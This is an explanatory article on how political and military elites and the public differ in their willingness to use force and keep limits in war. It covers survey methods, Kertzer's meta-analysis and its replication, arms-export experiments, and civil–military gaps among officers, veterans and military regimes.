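# How elites and the public differ in willingness to use force and abandon restraint in war

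## What is an elite–public gap, and how is it measured?

An elite–public gap is a difference between how people who help decide on war and ordinary citizens answer the same question. Such gaps matter because a small number of people in any country vote for, plan and order wars, while most survey evidence about war comes from everyone else. Elites may be more hawkish than the public, meaning more ready to use military force, they may hold to limits that the public would drop, or the two groups may hardly differ.

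The debate over whom to survey has been sharpest in research on nuclear weapons. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues 2025) cites a database of about ninety academic articles on the non-use of nuclear weapons from the past decade, more than 40 per cent of which rely mainly on surveys. Critics have long objected that these surveys ask the public about a decision that only a handful of officials will ever face. Researchers responded by putting the same scenarios to politicians, officials and military officers.

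### Who counts as an elite

*How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* (Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund, 2021) uses a definition from earlier work, in which elites are core decision makers who hold top positions, rank highest in their branch and have significant influence over social and political change. Its examples include presidents, prime ministers, legislators, ambassadors and senior judges. For decisions on war, it is more useful to count only people whose positions give them influence over those decisions, which would exclude a senior family-court judge, for example.

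Studies in this field use "elite" for five kinds of respondent. Legislators vote on wars and military budgets, and in a democracy they answer to voters. Officials in foreign and defence ministries draft the options leaders choose from, and most keep their jobs when the government changes. Serving officers plan and carry out attacks, train in the law of war and are responsible for the lives of their troops. Cadets at military academies are easier to survey in large numbers than colonels, but they have not yet commanded troops in war, so their answers are better evidence of who enters the officer corps than of how officers make decisions. Outside experts, such as academics and think-tank analysts, know the subject and sometimes advise on it, but they don't vote on wars or command troops.

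These groups should be kept separate because they differ in what they know, whom they answer to and how a mistake would affect them. Military samples need particular care. Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) used a YouGov survey of 750 members of the general population and 750 people who were either on active duty or veterans. This is a sensible way to compare Americans with and without military training, but not commanders with the public, because military service alone doesn't give someone a say over a nuclear strike.

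Presidents and prime ministers almost never take part in experiments, so researchers use advisers, diplomats, cabinet members and high-ranking officers as proxies. An easier method is to ask ordinary citizens to imagine that they are the leader. Dietrich and colleagues warn against this, citing an experiment by Jonathan Renshon and Joshua Kertzer in which the role made hawkish citizens more hawkish and dovish citizens more dovish. Smetana and colleagues used the same method with people closer to power, asking British members of parliament and British and American government employees to imagine themselves as their country's national security adviser. MPs are closer to that role than members of the public, but few have ever briefed a prime minister on a nuclear strike.

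### Survey experiments and paired experiments

An ordinary poll can record how many people favour a strike but does little to explain why. A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents different versions of a scenario, so researchers can trace differences in the answers to the changes in wording.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), 2,957 American adults read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States was on course to win. The article's estimate of further American deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, depending on the group. Within each group, about half read that a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians, and the rest read that it would kill 2 million. Participants were assigned at random, so groups of about 200 people should be similar in age, politics and temperament. If one group supports the strike more than another, the number in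 the article is the most likely cause. Comparisons with a group that saw no estimate of American deaths are weaker, because that group answered five weeks after the others and news in between could also have changed its answers.

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable with one another, but it doesn't make the whole sample resemble the country. The participants in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* were paid volunteers from Prolific, an online survey platform, in roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. This design is better suited to studying what changes people's minds than to estimating how many Americans would back a strike. To estimate national support, researchers usually weight a public sample to match the national population.

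In a paired experiment, researchers run the same survey experiment on an elite sample and a public sample. This allows two comparisons, which are easy to confuse.

### The level gap and the response gap

The level gap is the difference between the share of elites and the share of the public who support something. The response gap is the difference in how much the two groups' answers change when one detail of the scenario changes. Suppose researchers describe a strike with a less effective weapon to half of each sample and a strike with a more effective weapon to the other half. The figures in this table are invented.

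| Support for the strike (invented figures) | Less effective weapon | More effective weapon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Legislators | 15% | 35% | +20 points |
| Officers | 40% | 75% | +35 points |

Legislators are 25 points below the public in both columns, so the level gap is 25 points. Both groups move by 20 points, so the response gap is zero. Officers start level with the public but respond more strongly to the better weapon, so their level gap is zero in one column and 15 points in the other, and their response gap is 15 points. In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz use the usual technical term for each group's movement, its average treatment effect, and the test is whether the elites' effect differs from the citizens'.

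Judged by the level gap alone, these legislators are restrained, but the same argument raises their support by as much as it raises the public's. A large enough advantage might therefore persuade a majority of them. When the response gap is zero, an experiment on the public is a fair guide to what would sway legislators, but a poor guide to how many of them would say yes.

Pooling legislators and officers would misrepresent both groups. With equal numbers of each, the combined "elite" figure would be 27.5% for the weaker weapon and 55% for the stronger, slightly below the public's figure each time, which would suggest mild elite restraint.

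Whether the response gap is zero also depends on the scale. In the table, support rises by the same number of percentage points in both groups, but legislators' support more than doubles while the public's rises by half. Many researchers analyse such answers with logistic regression, which uses odds (the share in favour divided by the share against) instead of percentage points. On that scale the better weapon multiplies legislators' odds of support by about 3 and the public's by 2.25, so there is a response gap. Differences in percentage points are easier to read, but a claim that two groups respond alike is safest when it holds under both methods.

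Elite samples tend to have a higher share of men, older people and graduates than the public, so part of any gap may be a composition effect, meaning that it comes from these demographic differences and would exist even if the elites did not hold their positions.

### Preferring a strike and approving of one

The wording of the question can also produce a gap. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* compares two questions that the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about their Iran scenario, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* adapts. One was whether respondents would prefer the ground war or the airstrike, and the other was how much they would approve or disapprove if the United States went ahead with the airstrike.

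Preference and approval questions call for different judgements. A preference question makes respondents choose between two courses of action, so someone who is nearly indifferent counts the same as someone who is certain, unless the survey also asks how strong the preference is, as *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* did. An approval question asks respondents to judge a decision the leader has already made. Someone who would have continued the ground war may still approve of the strike because they trust the leader's information, want to stand behind the country in wartime, or consider the strike a tolerable second choice. Suppose 45 of 100 respondents prefer the strike and would approve of it, and 12 of the other 55 would also approve if the president ordered it. Preference is then 45% and approval 57%. Approval can also be lower than preference, when people choose a strike as the lesser evil but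 cannot bring themselves to approve of it.

The difference between asking what people prefer or recommend and asking whether they approve matters more for elites than for the public. An adviser or a general can influence a decision before the order is given, while most citizens learn of it afterwards and can only approve or disapprove. Smetana and colleagues therefore asked their MPs and government employees how likely they were to advise a nuclear strike, on a seven-point scale. They asked separately how likely the president or prime minister was to prefer one, which is a forecast about someone else. Comparing the MPs' advice with the public's approval would create a gap through the difference in questions alone.

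Loose reporting adds to the confusion between approval and preference. A Scientific American article on the Sagan and Valentino study uses "approve" for answers to the preference question. According to *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (2019), polls on attacking North Korea gave conflicting results partly because pollsters switched between "support", "approve" and "prefer". Many polls also described vague scenarios, and few estimated the number of deaths.

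### Why small elite samples matter

A public survey can easily reach a thousand people, but a country may have only a few hundred legislators, and most of them will not answer. Suppose 117 members of a 650-seat parliament do. The margin of error is the distance from the true figure within which about 95 in 100 random samples of that size would fall. The usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. At a 50% share, the margin is about 9 points for 117 respondents and about 3 points for a random sample of 1,000 citizens.

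The margin of error shrinks when the sample is a large part of a small population. This poll covers 117 of the parliament's 650 members, or 18%, so the margin is multiplied by √((650 − 117)/(650 − 1)), which is 0.91, bringing it down to about 8 points. The margin is also narrower when a view is rare. At 15% support, it is about 6.5 points before the correction. But the formula assumes a random sample. If the members who ignore pollsters are also the ones who sit on the defence committee, the poll's error can be much larger than the calculated margin.

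Estimates from small samples are even less precise in experiments, because the sample is split into groups. With 117 legislators in groups of 58 and 59, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 18 points. Adding a public sample of 1,000, also split in half, gives a margin of about 19 points on the response gap. The margin on a level gap, with everyone answering the same version, is roughly 10 points. If only 117 officers took part, the 15-point response gap between officers and the public in the invented table would be smaller than the margin of error. A paired experiment that finds "no significant difference" in how legislators and the public respond may therefore be compatible with a large difference.

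Smetana and colleagues describe a trade-off between how elite the respondents are and how many of them there are. They surveyed 103 MPs and attributed the imprecision of one of their estimates for MPs mainly to the sample size. Their samples of 420 American and 406 British government employees gave more precise estimates, but these were people in policy jobs, recruited through Prolific, who were further from cabinet decisions than MPs. Every study faces this trade-off, though researchers can reduce it by giving each respondent several scenarios or by combining many paired experiments.

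### The limits at stake

Restraint means refusing or limiting a kind of weapon or attack even when it offers a military advantage. A scenario can therefore test restraint only if the weapon or attack in it offers such an advantage. In one scenario by Smetana and colleagues, the nuclear option has a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons but causes more collateral damage, while the conventional option has only a moderate chance of destroying them.

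The nuclear taboo is the proposed norm that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable, whatever the advantage. Nina Tannenwald, the scholar most associated with the idea, framed it around first use and suggested that it might extend to retaliation. T. V. Paul has argued instead for a tradition of non-use, which rests partly on states' concern for their reputations. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested the taboo experimentally, contrasting an act that people find unthinkable with one that they judge by its military usefulness. A more effective warhead should matter to someone who is weighing costs but not to someone who holds the taboo. Low support for nuclear use is therefore not enough to establish a taboo, because the support must also be unaffected by military advantage.

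Noncombatant immunity is the principle that civilians must not be deliberately attacked. Proportionality is the legal rule that the civilian harm expected from an attack on a military target must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A scenario about bombing a city to force a surrender tests immunity, while one about firing missiles at military sites with civilians nearby tests proportionality. Someone can firmly oppose deliberate attacks on civilians and still accept a lot of civilian harm as proportionate.

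An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions for a human to accept or reject. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, a survey of the public in nine countries, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) place both on a scale of how much authority people hand to machines, and vary separately whether the use is lethal. They note that a human who is formally in charge may have little real control, and that meaningful control requires that the person can understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, step in when it goes wrong and answer for the outcome. An officer who approves each recommended target in a few seconds is by definition using a decision-support system, but in practice may be close to operating an autonomous weapon.

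## Do elites and the public think differently about foreign policy in general?

Scholars long assumed that people in power reason differently from everyone else, and on the whole better. One influential version of this belief concerns democratic rights. In 1964 the political scientist Herbert McClosky reported that Americans who had attended national party conventions were much more committed to democratic norms than the general public. A 2007 review concluded that, where the two groups differ, elites are "clearly more democratic than ordinary publics". Supporters of this view thought that holding office teaches restraint, because politicians learn that their opponents can later turn any unfair tactic against them. Populists also believe in a large gap, but think that ordinary people are the principled ones and that power corrupts.

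In *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) tested both beliefs on about 300 state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the American public. On abstract questions, such as whether a majority may ban the expression of certain opinions, politicians were more committed to minority rights than the public, as McClosky had found. Bram then ran five experiments in which principle conflicted with party advantage. Three varied only whether the respondent's own party held the majority. In the other two, opposing an undemocratic policy would disadvantage the respondent or their party. In all five, many politicians chose their party's advantage, about as readily as the public did.

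Bram studied domestic politics and surveyed no national leaders, so his results don't apply directly to war. But they suggest that abstract questions can exaggerate how principled elites are. A legislator may agree more readily than a voter that armies must never attack civilians, yet make the same choice when attacking a city would save thousands of soldiers. Scenarios in which restraint means giving something up are better evidence than statements of principle.

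### Kertzer's 162 paired treatments

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, put the old belief to a much broader test in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected 26 studies in which other researchers had run the same experiment on political elites and on either the general public or a convenience sample, meaning people who are easy to recruit, such as students. The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar people. Each study randomly assigned participants to different versions of a scenario. Together, the studies contained 162 treatments, the details that differed between versions.

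For each treatment he calculated the response gap, and then tested whether it was larger than chance would explain.

Initially, 39 of the 162 gaps (24%) counted as statistically significant, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if the two groups really responded alike (a p-value below 0.05). But by that standard, 162 tests would produce about eight false alarms on average even if there were no real gaps. Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

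The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with a threshold that rises with its rank. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 0.05 × 1/162, or about 0.0003, for the smallest p-value and 0.05 × 19/162, or about 0.006, for the 19th smallest. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so does every smaller one. Nineteen of the 162 gaps, or 11.7%, were significant.

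Kertzer concluded that treatments affect elites and the public to a similar degree about 88% of the time, but the two groups are not identical in his data. The 39 gaps he first counted are almost five times as many as chance alone would produce. With false positives limited to an expected 5% of the gaps found, only about one of the 19 remaining gaps should be a false positive.

### Opinion surveys and composition effects

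Kertzer also compared opinions without an experiment, using surveys that put the same foreign policy questions to "foreign policy leaders" and to nationally representative samples of Americans. The 12 survey waves between 1975 and 2018 included 1,504 matched questions, with answers from 5,741 elites and 20,479 members of the public.

Peez, a political scientist at Goethe University Frankfurt, calculated the correlation between elite and public answers for each wave. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups' answers rise and fall exactly together from question to question, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. In the raw data, the correlation ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986, so the 2016 figure must have at least doubled. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from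 what Peez calls "mundane" differences between elites and the public, such as education, age and income.

This is a composition effect. Suppose that 50% of men and 30% of women support a strike, whether or not they hold office. Support is then 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 40% in a public that is half men, and 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46% in a legislature that is 80% men. Support is 6 points higher in the legislature even though holding office has not changed anyone's views.

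To separate the effect of elites' make-up from the effect of holding office, researchers estimate how the public would answer if it had the same make-up as the elite, then compare that estimate with the elite's actual answer. The table shows this comparison for three invented legislatures, each 80% men.

| Invented legislature | Public's support | Public's support if 80% were men | Legislature's actual support | Raw level gap | Gap left after adjustment |
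|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 46% | 46% | +6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | 46% | 55% | +15 | +9 |
| C | 40% | 46% | 40% | 0 | −6 |

In legislature B, composition explains 6 of the 15 points, and the other 9 need some other explanation. Legislature C has the same overall level of support as the public, but its members are 6 points less supportive than members of the public of the same sex, so composition can hide a difference as well as create one.

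It can also produce a response gap. If a more effective weapon raises men's support by 30 points and women's by 10, support rises by 20 points among the public and 26 in the legislature, even though men and women in office respond just as other men and women do.

Adjustment accounts only for the traits that researchers measured. People who run for parliament or stay in the army for twenty years may differ from their neighbours in ambition or attitudes to authority, which a survey that records only age, sex and education will miss. Any gap between elites and the public that remains after adjustment is therefore not necessarily an effect of holding office.

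Whether to adjust for the makeup of each group depends on the question. Adjusted figures are better for explaining why elites differ from the public, or for estimating what would happen if more women entered a legislature. Raw figures are better for predicting how the present legislature would vote on a war, because a gap that comes from the legislature's makeup still affects its votes.

Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* that American foreign policy elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The study used seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public. This misperception could affect decisions even where elites and the public agree, because a senator who supports a military commitment may vote against it if they wrongly expect voters to oppose it.

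### What the replication found

Guntermann and Lenz reread all 26 studies and removed 23 treatments they judged did not belong in the analysis. Twelve were placebo tests from an experiment on newspaper op-eds, which checked whether an op-ed changed opinions on issues it did not discuss. Neither elites nor the public should respond to a placebo, so including these tests makes the two groups look more similar than they are. The other 11 were further placebos, questions unrelated to politics, or checks on whether respondents had taken in the treatment.

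Removing them made little difference. Sixteen of the remaining 139 gaps (still 12%) were significant after correction. Because many of the elite samples were small, Guntermann and Lenz then combined similar treatments within the same study to get more precise estimates. Of the resulting 90 comparisons, 21 (23%) were significant after correction. They judged that Kertzer's finding had survived, since most gaps were still not significant, though the share of significant gaps had almost doubled.

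Their more damaging finding was that few of the treatments had any detectable effect. Only 28 significantly changed the public's answers, and only 30 changed the elites'. Guntermann and Lenz give the total number of treatments as 139 in one place and 162 in another, but on either count most treatments moved neither group. When both groups ignore a detail, the gap between their responses is zero, but we can't infer from this how they would respond to something that mattered to them.

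Respondents may have skimmed the text, or they may have read it carefully and thought the detail irrelevant. In the second case, the two groups really are alike, at least on that point. A manipulation check, a question that tests whether respondents took in the detail, can help tell these cases apart, but researchers reported one for only 13 of the 139 treatments. Six of those 13 showed a significant gap.

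Small samples may have hidden other effects. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that political science studies have an average power of 11%, meaning that on average they have an 11% chance of detecting a real effect. A response gap is harder to detect than a single effect because it combines the errors in two estimates.

The gaps were much more common where the treatments worked. Guntermann and Lenz report these shares, all after the correction for multiple tests:

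| Treatments | Significant response gaps |
|---|---|
| Neither group's answers changed significantly | 7% |
| The public's answers changed significantly | 43% (12 of 28) |
| Elites' answers changed significantly | 63% (19 of 30) |
| Both groups' answers changed significantly | 63% |

These figures cannot simply replace Kertzer's 12%, because selecting the treatments that worked also selects estimates exaggerated by chance. Suppose a treatment really raises support by 5 points in both groups, and researchers test it on 100 legislators and 1,000 citizens. The legislators' change has to reach about 20 points to be statistically significant, so only estimates that are far too high (or, occasionally, far too low) will qualify. Of those, about 40% would also show a significant gap between the two groups' responses at the usual 5% level, although no gap exists. This probably inflates the 63% for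 elites.

Chance is a weaker explanation for the 43%, because public samples are usually larger and give more accurate estimates. Choosing treatments that moved the public is therefore much less likely to create false gaps. Still, the 43% is only 12 out of 28, which Guntermann and Lenz consider too small a number for strong conclusions. Elites and the public probably respond differently more often than Kertzer's 12% suggests, but nobody yet knows how much more often.

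Guntermann and Lenz also compared elite and public answers in the control groups, which saw no treatment. Across all the studies, the correlation was 0.87 without any adjustment for demographics. That is close to the top of the range Kertzer found after adjustment, and the studies cover many subjects besides foreign policy.

### How much of this evidence is about war?

Guntermann and Lenz's replication and its appendix do not sort the treatments by subject, so they do not show how many concern the use of force. Most of the subjects they describe have little to do with war. The seven of the 26 studies that appear in the reference list with full titles cover topics including op-eds, lobbying, the electoral effects of bureaucratic power and the use of a question on ethnic background in surveys.

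Only one of the seven, a 2006 study by Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz, mentions military affairs in its title. They compared how elite and non-elite samples responded to a foreign situation and concluded that the two made very different decisions. Guntermann and Lenz single out the study as an exception to the close match they found between control groups. One older study cannot establish that war is different, but it is a reason not to assume that an average across lobbying and op-eds also holds for air strikes.

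Election violence is another exception. Steven Rosenzweig found that ordinary people expected voters to punish candidates who supported political violence, while elites thought that supporting it might, if anything, help a candidate. Guntermann and Lenz suggest that the elites' mistake could encourage politicians to promote violence. Even when elites and the public rarely disagree overall, a few of their disagreements can have serious consequences.

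### Arms exports to governments that abuse human rights

Arms exports are closer to decisions about war, and they put a moral principle in conflict with a national benefit. In *Trading Arms, Trading Values* (2026), Christoph Steinert and Tobias Risse studied whether citizens put human rights ahead of political and economic benefits more than politicians do. Their project surveyed members of the German Bundestag and the British House of Commons, along with representative samples of both populations, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Research project on attitudes towards arms exports in European democracies*.

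Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* describes four experiments on arms sales, which produced no evidence that elites and the public think differently. Human rights violations by the buyer and benefits to the exporting country both influenced support for a sale, but citizens were no more likely than members of parliament to put human rights first. All the samples tended to oppose selling arms to governments that violate human rights, even when the benefits were high.

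It is hard to know how large a gap such an experiment could have missed, but a survey experiment on the Israeli public gives a sense of scale. In *Should we sell arms to human rights violators* (Efrat and Yair 2023), human rights violations raised opposition to an arms sale by 21 percentage points. Suppose that British voters respond as strongly, and that researchers survey 1,000 of them and 117 MPs, with each person judging one scenario. The experiment would detect the difference between the two groups only about one time in five if MPs responded half as strongly as voters, and slightly more than half the time if MPs ignored human rights completely. Asking each MP to judge several scenarios would improve these odds.

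Steinert and Risse's results count against the idea that politicians readily trade human rights for profit while voters object. But as the Prague centre's summary acknowledges, democratic governments often sell arms to abusive states despite public opposition, and the attitudes of members of parliament, which are similar to the public's, cannot explain this. One possible reason is that in Britain and Germany the government decides on export licences, and most members of parliament have no part in individual decisions. Ministers may hold different views, or they may share the views of backbenchers but face pressure from allies and manufacturers that a survey does not reproduce.

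### What similar responses leave open

Elite and public opinion can be perfectly correlated even if the two groups disagree about whether to go to war. Suppose a survey describes four military operations, and the public supports them at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, while legislators support them at 5%, 25%, 45% and 65%. The correlation is 1 because legislators' support is exactly 15 points lower each time, yet the third operation has majority support only among the public. The high correlations in the opinion surveys and the control groups can therefore occur alongside large gaps in the level of support. They are good evidence that elites and the public agree on which policies are better and worse, but weaker evidence that they find the same policies acceptable.

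Showing that two groups respond alike is also harder than failing to show that they differ. Researchers would have to decide how small a response gap is too small to matter, then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger. If they chose 5 percentage points and asked each person one question, they would need about 3,100 elites and 3,100 members of the public to get the margin of error that low. No national parliament in Europe has close to that many members. Peez's experiment on the war in Ukraine, which separates what people believe beforehand from the decisions they make in a scenario, includes 253 American executive staffers, a large elite sample for this field. With 1,000 citizens for comparison and one answer per person, the margin of error on the response gap would still be about 14 points.

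Combining many experiments, as Kertzer did, is the best way around this limit, but an average across many topics can hide those on which elites and the public differ. Nuclear weapons may be one such topic, since several studies have found elites much less willing than the public to use them. The average also pools politicians, civil servants and military officers, who may differ from the public in opposite directions.

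## Are military officers more ready to use force than civilians?

Officers know more about war than other elites, and scholars have disagreed since the 1950s about how that knowledge affects their judgement. Researchers call the difference between military and civilian opinion the civil–military gap. *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?* (Zwald and Berejikian, 2022) traces the idea to Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist who contrasted a "liberal society" with the "conservative military mind" in 1957. The term covers two comparisons, because officers may differ both from the civilian officials involved in decisions about war and from the public. They could be more cautious than the officials but more hawkish than the public.

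### Two views of a military career

One view is that a military career makes people favour force. Officers train for years in the use of violence and may come to see it as the answer to problems that a diplomat would handle by other means. Officers who want money for tanks also have to persuade the government that tanks are useful, and may come to believe it themselves after making that case for long enough. *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012) reviews this literature, including Todd Sechser's argument that ties to the military bias people towards escalating quickly.

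Huntington thought that professional officers see war as a last resort, and that "the military man rarely favors war". He also thought that they judge other states more by their capabilities than by their intentions, so they see many threats and want larger forces. Morris Janowitz, a sociologist who surveyed American officers, also thought that civilians were wrong to see professional soldiers as militarists. Officers have reason to be cautious because their own troops would be the ones to die, a failed campaign can end a general's career, and many officers believe that civilians underestimate the toll of war.

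Richard Betts complicated both views in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), a study of the advice that American presidents received. Horowitz and Stam reanalysed a table from the book, leaving out commanders in the field. They found that senior officers in the early Cold War were no more supportive than civilian officials of deploying troops or going to war, but were more supportive of escalating a war once it had begun. Leaving out field commanders matters because presidents may find it hardest to refuse requests from a commander whose troops are already under fire.

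If Betts is right, the same officers can look hawkish or dovish depending on the question. The figures in this table are invented.

| Preferred option (invented figures) | 100 civilian officials | 100 officers |
|---|---|---|
| No military action | 50 | 65 |
| A limited strike or small force | 30 | 7 |
| A large force | 20 | 28 |

Whether military officers or civilian officials appear more hawkish can depend on the survey question. Suppose 50% of officials and 35% of officers favor using some force, and that 40% of those officials and 80% of those officers would choose a large deployment. A survey that asks whether to use any force would find the officials more hawkish, but one that offers only a large deployment could find the officers more hawkish, by 28% to 20%. If the president then ruled out a large force, some of the officers who wanted one might prefer to do nothing, which would widen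 the gap over whether to act.

### What American officers thought in 1998–99

The best-known evidence comes from a survey of officers, civilian elites and the public conducted in 1998 and 1999 by the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a consortium of universities in North Carolina. *Twice the Citizen*, which reuses the data, reports a military sample of 2,901 active-duty officers and cadets. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so sampling error is a much smaller problem here than in surveys of legislators.

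In *Choosing Your Battles*, Feaver and Gelpi used the survey to compare military elites with civilian elites who had served and those who had not. Civilian elites who had never served were more likely to advocate force than either officers or civilian elites with military experience. They were also more willing to extend American foreign policy to causes such as human rights, while officers preferred the traditional Cold War agenda. Civilians without military service were more willing to use force in small steps, whereas officers wanted it to be decisive. The officers' view matched the Powell doctrine, General Colin Powell's principle that the United States should fight only for clear aims and with overwhelming force.

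The officers' restraint therefore depended on the mission. Horowitz and Stam note that in the same survey, people with military experience tended to see China as a greater threat than people without it did. Huntington's theory would predict both strong concern about other states' military power and little enthusiasm for wars that do not affect the balance of power.

Some of the caution about starting wars may rest on a mistaken belief about the public. After Vietnam, many politicians and officers concluded that Americans would abandon any war in which soldiers died. According to a review for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, Feaver and Gelpi set out to disprove this idea of "casualty phobia". *Casualty Aversion*, a Naval War College paper addressed to policy makers and senior officers, also rejects it. The paper describes a public that takes cues from political leaders and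 weighs an operation's losses against its benefits and chances of success. Officers who oppose an intervention because they think voters will not tolerate casualties may therefore be mistaken, and a few opinion polls could end their opposition.

These findings may not generalize, for two reasons. First, the researchers surveyed people in peacetime, when recent American interventions had been in places such as Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia. Officers who disliked those missions had not yet had to consider an invasion of Afghanistan. Second, the results show level gaps but not response gaps.

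Civilian leaders who had served in the military held similar positions to those who had not, so comparing the two groups helps to separate the effects of military experience from those of high office. But the veterans were probably older and more likely to be men, which could explain part of the difference between the groups.

### Veterans in government

Surveys record peacetime opinions, while historical records can show whether governments with more veterans behaved differently. Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?*, examined American involvement from 1816 to 1992 in militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. When veterans made up a larger share of the executive branch and the legislature, the United States was less likely to start a dispute, but it escalated further in the disputes that did occur.

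Both results fit Betts's account, but the finding about escalation could also arise because some governments stay out of minor crises. Suppose two governments each face ten crises, three of them grave, and both would fight hard in a grave crisis and lightly in a minor one. If the first government intervenes in all ten, 30% of its disputes become serious. If the second intervenes only in the three grave ones, all of its disputes become serious, even though it is no more inclined to escalate than the first.

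It is also hard to isolate the influence of veterans in one country's history, because their numbers in government rise in the decades after a large war, when the public may be tired of fighting and the country may face different enemies. But the pattern on starting disputes matches the 1998–99 survey, and the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so together they are fairly persuasive about the United States.

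### Leaders who served and leaders who fought

Military service may affect leaders differently depending on whether they saw combat. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam 2014) separates leaders who saw combat from those who served without it. It uses the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004, and counts leaders as having combat experience if they had deployed to a combat zone where enemy action put their lives at risk. The leaders most likely to start disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat.

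In the 2012 draft of the article, Horowitz and Stam used logistic regression to estimate each leader's chance of starting a dispute in a given year, controlling for the country's power, the leader's age, whether the country was an extreme autocracy and whether another state had recently challenged it. Leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat had 46% higher odds of starting a dispute than leaders who had never served (the coefficient was 0.378, and e^0.378 is 1.46). That would raise a 10% chance in a given year to about 14%. For wars, which are much rarer, the odds were 93% higher.

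For leaders with combat experience, the coefficient for starting disputes was 0.011, close to zero. They were significantly less likely to start disputes than leaders who had served without fighting, but no less likely than leaders who had never served. This gives both older views some support, since service without combat made leaders more ready to use force, as critics of the military expect, and combat seems to have cancelled that effect. The results do not support the stronger claim that people who have seen war are more peaceful leaders than civilians.

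In the same draft, the effect of service without combat is concentrated in extreme autocracies. Leaders there who had served without combat were about 15 percentage points more likely to start a dispute in a given year than those who had never served, and combat veterans were about 8 points more likely. Elsewhere, the difference for leaders who had served without combat was only about 1 point, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a 4-point decrease to a 6-point increase. The evidence that serving without combat makes elected leaders more warlike is therefore weak.

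Horowitz and Stam considered whether countries expecting a war might choose leaders with a military past, which would make military service look like a cause of conflict. They report that their results also held for leaders who came to power largely by chance. But even if their estimates were perfect, they would describe former soldiers, usually decades after they left the army. Politics also affects which former soldiers reach office. As Horowitz and Stam point out, Americans elected Dwight Eisenhower president rather than the more aggressive generals Douglas MacArthur or Curtis LeMay.

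### When soldiers govern

Countries under military rule come closer to showing how officers act when nobody can overrule them. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) was the first quantitative test of the belief that officers are more cautious than civilians in a crisis. It found that states under military rule were significantly more prone to start militarised conflicts than states under civilian control.

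Sechser suggests that civilian oversight may explain why officers in countries like the United States are cautious. Officers may have strong incentives to promote the use of force, but hold back when civilian leaders can punish them if it fails. If so, surveys of American officers measure how officers behave under supervision, and they might show less restraint if civilian control weakened.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, generals may be more likely to seize power in countries that already face hostile neighbours, in which case the danger could cause both the military rule and the conflicts. Second, officers who mount coups are not typical of their profession. They risk execution if they fail, so those who go on to govern are probably unusually willing to take risks. Horowitz and Stam's draft supports this second point, since in military regimes, but not elsewhere, leaders with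 combat experience were the more dispute-prone.

According to *How Civilian Control May Breed the Use of Force*, strong civilian control may also make war easier by giving the use of force more legitimacy. The argument applies only under certain conditions, including an already militaristic political culture and an external trigger. This is compatible with Sechser's finding, which concerns averages across many states. A government with obedient generals may start fewer wars than a junta and still find it easier to start a war that its generals would have advised against.

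### Do armies attract hawks or make them?

Officers could differ from civilians before they join, which researchers call selection, or military life could change them, which researchers call socialisation. Broader recruitment would narrow the gap if selection explains it, but if socialisation does, the new recruits would come to think like the old ones.

Comparing officers with civilians cannot show whether officers already held different views when they joined or developed them in service. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare recruits with other people their age before training starts, or follow the same people through their careers. Even then, officers who dislike the army's outlook may leave early, so those who remain can seem to have changed their views when the group's membership has changed instead.

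Researchers writing on a London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2022) compared American veterans with non-veterans. They found signs that more conservative people were more likely to volunteer and that service then moderated their views, mainly on social issues. Veterans were still more conservative than other Americans. That research concerned ideology in general. On protecting civilians, *The moral foundations of restraint* (Bell, Gift and Monten, 2022) found that differences between Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning cadets partly persisted after military training.

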